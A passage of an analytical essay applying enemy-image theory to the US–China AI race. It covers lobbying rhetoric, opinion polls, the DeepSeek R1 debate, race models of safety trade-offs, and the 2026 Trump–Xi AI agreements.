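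In the security dilemma, each government is sure that its own weapons threaten nobody. To understand a rival's fear, its officials have to imagine being afraid of something they consider harmless. Landau-Wells's participants failed at this task, even though they were thinking about fellow Americans and nobody was trying to deceive them.

In another experiment in Abbe's review, Daniel Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The Americans wanted de-escalation but generally thought that Chinese citizens preferred to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people assumed that the Chinese shared their own preference, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of a competitive people bent on dominance. Neither method involves learning anything about Chinese citizens, although projecting one's own preference can give the right answer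 if the two publics happen to want the same thing.

Abbe's broader argument about culture is harder to accept. Abbe reports that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character, whereas East Asians consider more of the circumstances, which should give Chinese observers an advantage in reading a rival. Yet in the 2016 experiment the Chinese respondents were the more suspicious group, and the one that escalated when the other side stepped back. Abbe replies that competition brings its own biases and that East Asians' readiness to take another's perspective may extend only to friends. If so, general habits of thought are a poor guide to how either public will judge the other in a crisis.

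### Asking instead of imagining

Abbe instead recommends perspective seeking, which means getting information about the rival's interests and motives and checking one's assumptions against it. It can also mean offering information. In 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned the Chinese general Li Zuocheng because Beijing feared an imminent American attack. Milley could give Beijing information that it could not have obtained by imagining the American point of view.

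Abbe recommends that the United States teach officials about the history and culture of conflict, recruit more people with bicultural backgrounds, and pay for language training and study abroad. Abbe also recommends planning techniques such as the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and works out why. Because haste and fatigue push people towards snap judgments, Abbe advises leaders to slow decisions down and make sure staff get enough rest. The advice to slow down fits Pomeroy's experiment, in which Americans under time pressure saw more threat from China.

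The recommendations are sensible but have less evidence behind them than the diagnosis does. Much of the research Abbe reviews shows that people misjudge others, but little of it shows that training helps officials judge a hostile government. Perspective seeking can also fail, because a rival with bad intentions will lie when asked, and an observer with an enemy image will expect a lie even when the answer is true. It therefore works best where the answer can be checked, for example by inspecting a site or comparing officials' public statements with what they tell their own side.

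### From respondents to governments

Governments decide in groups, so it matters whether colleagues correct each other's stereotypes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) examined a closely related question in a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less when they received new information. First impressions may therefore count for more in a committee than any later signal, including one that requires a sacrifice from the sender.

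Groups may change their estimates less partly because they start with higher ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an individual thinks it 60 percent likely that a rival will stand firm and a group thinks it 90 percent likely. The rival then gives way on a minor point, which an irresolute state is twice as likely to do as a resolute one. By Bayes' rule, the individual's estimate should fall 17 points, to 43 percent, and the group's only 8, to 82 percent. The group would be too stubborn only if it lowered its estimate by less than that, so the high starting estimate may be the more serious problem. Resolve also differs from hostility, since a peaceful state can be very determined to defend itself.

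*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies, including valuing a proposal less because it came from the other side. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones.

Experiments on ordinary citizens may be a better guide to how presidents and generals respond than critics often assume. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public and found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between them. Still, Ghosn and Bayram themselves expect dehumanizing images to influence leaders less, because leaders see secret intelligence. Kertzer's comparison also does not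 show that Chinese officials would have responded to a de-escalation as Chinese citizens did in 2016, and officials have direct dealings with the other side that a questionnaire cannot reproduce.

Using invented scenarios is also less of a problem than it looks. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated a range of survey experiments while changing how hypothetical and how detailed they were. Calling a situation hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding detail weakened the effects. A real crisis has far more detail than any survey, so one phrase or instruction probably has a smaller effect there than the experiments suggest.

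Repetition could work in the other direction. Ghosn and Bayram measured support in the same survey that showed people Ramsey's words, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted a week. They also point out that Americans had heard this sort of language about Iran for decades, and that their text only brought it back to mind. The group who read the milder statement had lived through those decades too, so the 0.4-point drop measures the effect of one more reminder and excludes any effect of the earlier language.

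## Enemy images in the US–China AI race

Americans have heard about an AI race with China since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In speeches and lobbying papers, people rarely rate a rival's power and culture as they would in a questionnaire, so matching their statements about the race to the images in Herrmann's theory requires inference. These statements are also an uncertain guide to belief, as Dulles's speeches were. A lobbyist, for example, may describe China as an enemy to get a meeting.

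### How each side describes the other

The Pentagon calls China its "pacing threat", the rival whose progress sets the pace for American planning. The term covers the threat and power in the enemy image, but not the unlimited aims or united leadership. Some American companies have gone further. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. This is close to a full enemy image because it describes a single party with one aim and a deadline. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google's submission, by contrast, described only a "global AI competition".

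OpenAI also contrasted American AI "built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian" Chinese AI. This ranking points towards the barbarian image rather than the enemy image, but the barbarian image involves a stronger rival, and OpenAI described China as still behind.

Chinese military writers call the United States the "strong enemy", and in March 2025 the state news agency Xinhua accused Washington of trying to strangle China's industrial development. Despite the military's wording, Xinhua's complaint fits the imperialist image better than the enemy image, and China's drive to make its own chips looks like the revolt that image theory associates with the imperialist image. The complaint fits poorly on culture, because people who hold the imperialist image see the other side's culture as superior, and Xinhua's complaint contains no admiration.

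*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which Chinese leaders have shifted the balance between controlling AI and promoting growth as their view of China's technological and economic position has changed. Image theory also gives relative power a large role, though here Beijing's view of its own power affects how it treats its own companies.

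### Copying and overtaking

Two common American claims, that China only copies and that China is about to overtake the United States, imply different images. A country that can only copy is weaker and less inventive, which is closer to the colony image and gives little reason for alarm. If China is about to overtake the United States, it is at least an equal and probably a threat. Someone could reconcile the two claims by supposing that China will take the lead through theft, which resembles the barbarian image. But copying can only close a gap, so they would still have to explain how China gets ahead. Cheap energy or more engineers might explain it, but then China would be doing more than copying.

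McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) offers a historical reason why the two claims coexist so easily. McInerney studied mostly American news coverage of the AI race in 2022 and 2023 and found an old habit of picturing Asia as both technologically backward and frighteningly advanced. Americans pictured Japan the same way in the 1980s. Japan was then a democracy and a military ally, so hostility from its government cannot explain the alarm.

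McInerney also found commentators who treated the race as a clash of civilisations. One traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties. Such claims look like stereotypes because they explain policy by national character. McInerney chose articles by their headlines from news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race", so the study can show that this language exists but not how common it is. McInerney accepts that criticism of the Chinese state's violence and authoritarian rule is legitimate.

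### American opinion

The American public is less hostile to China than the company submissions are. In January 2026, 28 percent of American adults called China an enemy, 60 percent called it a competitor and 10 percent called it a partner (Silver and Clancy, *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, 2026). The share who called it an enemy had been 42 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. Third Way's *Americans want to outperform China not fight it* (2026) reports a similar decline among voters since 2023.

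Talk of an AI race grew much louder after January 2025, while the share of Americans calling China an enemy fell. This is evidence against the simple view that such talk turns the public against China, but the survey question did not mention AI, and other things also changed, including the president. Between 2024 and 2025 the share fell by 14 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats. Over the next year it fell by another 8 points among Democrats and hardly moved among Republicans. By January 2026, 44 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats called China an enemy. Among Republicans, 55 percent of those aged 50 and over chose "enemy", compared with 32 percent of younger ones.

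People can also call China an enemy without holding an enemy image of it. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring. Russia invaded Ukraine in between, which may have given Americans a more obvious enemy for comparison. A durable schema should not weaken that much in a few months. The most popular answer, "competitor", matches none of the images in the theory.

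### One chip, four readings

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines how four groups discussed R1 in the following months: US officials, Chinese state media, users of the American forum Reddit and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China under US export controls.

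US officials saw the chip as a chokepoint whose controls were being evaded. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua presented DeepSeek's success as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Reddit users associated the chip with Nvidia's share price because the company had lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

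US officials and Xinhua could probably have kept their readings even if DeepSeek had failed. The officials could have said that the controls were working and should stay, and Xinhua could have called the failure proof of strangulation. Still, each side was partly right, because the controls did keep better hardware from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek did well anyway. The suspicion about Singapore is also more than a reflex, since investigators can check it by tracing shipments.

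Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, DeepSeek's R1 seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, yet US officials responded by calling for more energy and faster construction. Liu and Widder conclude that commentary about the race does not describe an existing fact, and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because Reddit users who discuss share prices may just care more about money than about geopolitics. A comparison of texts can show how people describe a competition, but budgets and military orders are better evidence of whether one exists.

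The Zhihu engineers shared Xinhua's pride but had a more modest view of Chinese strength, perhaps because they used the software themselves. Boulding thought that leaders and ordinary people in old nations mostly share one folk image, but here expertise seems to have divided people within one country.

### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction". He means the story that the US and China are both rushing towards AI so powerful that whichever country gets it first will dominate the other. One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in Transformer.

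Part of that evidence concerns who tells the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. These cases show that some people who tell the story stand to gain from it, but it may still be true.

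Chinese policy is better evidence of China's AI aims. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want AGI, but Chinese companies spend far less on it than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

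It is hard to tell whether China is holding back in AI by choice or because it lacks chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. An American official could reply that China would race if it could. Dulles likewise attributed Soviet good behaviour to a lack of means, and he was sometimes right. Seeing how Beijing acts if chips become plentiful would help show which explanation is correct.

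Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. Americans who believe in the race restrict chips and loosen regulation, Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country down, and people in China who favour caution lose influence. There is a little direct evidence for the last step, though it is only one person's remark. At a Shanghai meeting in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

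*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. It also points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. Enemy images should therefore influence judgments about AI more than judgments about missiles, because there are more gaps in the evidence for a schema to fill.

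### The case for a real rivalry

Bill Drexel makes the opposing case in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States should extend its lead in AI as far as it can. Both governments regard AI as potentially decisive in war, with uses from logistics to autonomous weapons. China has invested heavily in AI for surveillance and state control and sells such tools abroad. Drexel also thinks that China's safety culture is deficient despite its regulations, and that two nearly equal powers that cannot cooperate would drag down each other's standards. His argument does not depend on China racing to build AGI.

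China has publicly committed to becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so Americans did not invent that ambition. Its models are also strong. Abiri, who opposes racing, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that China only copies, but it does not show that China is about to overtake the United States.

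Drexel and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be right about China, because a government can have no plan for superintelligence and still use AI for censorship and war. They differ mainly over what the United States should do, and Drexel's argument on this has a gap. If the United States outsold China, fewer people would depend on Chinese AI, but this would not make Chinese labs more careful, and the pressure of falling further behind might make them less careful.

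Some people on each side hold views that meet the tests for a stereotype. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese scientists on a panel about the dangers of AI. Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treating China's speed as a threat and its caution as a trick is an example of the inherent bad faith model. Kelly could still be right about the propaganda, but experts told Semafor for *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition, and that Chinese state media mostly exploits divisions Americans already have.

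Critics of the race story risk a similar fault. They treat the absence of AGI from one Chinese plan as evidence for their view, but when another plan includes it, they call the wording cautious. Transformer's account partly avoids this by naming a move to centralise computing power as evidence that would count against its view.

Both sides also exaggerate the other's unity. OpenAI writes as if the Communist Party builds China's AI, but prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American view that larger language models lead to AGI, and some think AGI will need a body. Xinhua portrays America as bent on strangling China, but Americans are divided too. Anthropic wants tight chip controls, Nvidia has called them misguided, and David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, preferred to have Chinese AI running on American chips. This dispute also poses a problem for image theory, under which an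 enemy image should favour containment, because Americans who all talk about beating China disagree over whether to sell it chips.

### How enmity could change conduct

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

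When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where capabilities range from 0 to μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. With *n* teams, the cut also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals this added risk at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 percent at *e* = 1, 50 percent at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.25.

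The same payoffs can illustrate a choice the model leaves out, whether to race or yield. In this example with invented numbers, yielding lets the rival win, with a 90 percent chance that its AI is safe. Racing gives even odds of winning, but only a 60 percent chance that the winner's AI is safe. Yielding is then worth 0.9(1 − *e*) and racing 0.6(1 − *e*/2), so racing is the better choice once *e* exceeds 0.5.

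High enmity need not be a stereotype, because a rival's victory could really be terrible. But suppose the harm from that victory would be 0.4 and an enemy image makes it look like 0.6. The government then expects a payoff of 0.42 from racing and 0.36 from yielding, so it races. With the true harm, the expected payoff is 0.48 from racing and 0.54 from yielding, so yielding would have been better. The mistake raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 40 percent.

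Drexel's claim about Chinese safety culture would change the calculation even more. If yielding to a careless rival is only 60 percent safe, racing is the better choice at any level of enmity above zero. American officials therefore have at least as much reason to check their beliefs about how carefully Chinese labs work as to check their beliefs about Chinese hostility.

Races can also become dangerous without enmity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan chose the model's settings to produce the 18-month figure,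 so these results are illustrations rather than forecasts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Believing that China is about to overtake them could therefore make Americans less careful, even if they bore China no ill will.

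Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take the most care when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Talks should therefore lower the risk if they reduce enmity, but could raise it if they reveal how close the race is.

### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence",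 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Much of the detail comes from American officials, so Beijing may understand the terms differently.

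Hostile images evidently do not rule out agreements, since even governments that expect the worst of each other have reason to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during the Cold War. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the share of Americans calling China an enemy reached 42 percent that year.

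The 2026 agreements are weak evidence that the two countries can cooperate on anything harder, because they require little of either country. Nothing announced so far limits how fast either one develops AI, and Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Drexel had rated the prospects for cooperation as low on military norms and medium-low on catastrophic risks. The leaders have now reached agreements in both areas, but he was writing about substantive cooperation, and promises without a way to check them do not yet prove him wrong.

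The incident channel could become a better test. When an AI system causes harm across the border, each government will have to decide whether to admit an embarrassing failure to its rival. Officials on both sides could say now what they would accept as honest use of the channel, as Eisenhower did with the Austrian treaty. Unlike Dulles, they could then give the other side credit if it meets that standard.
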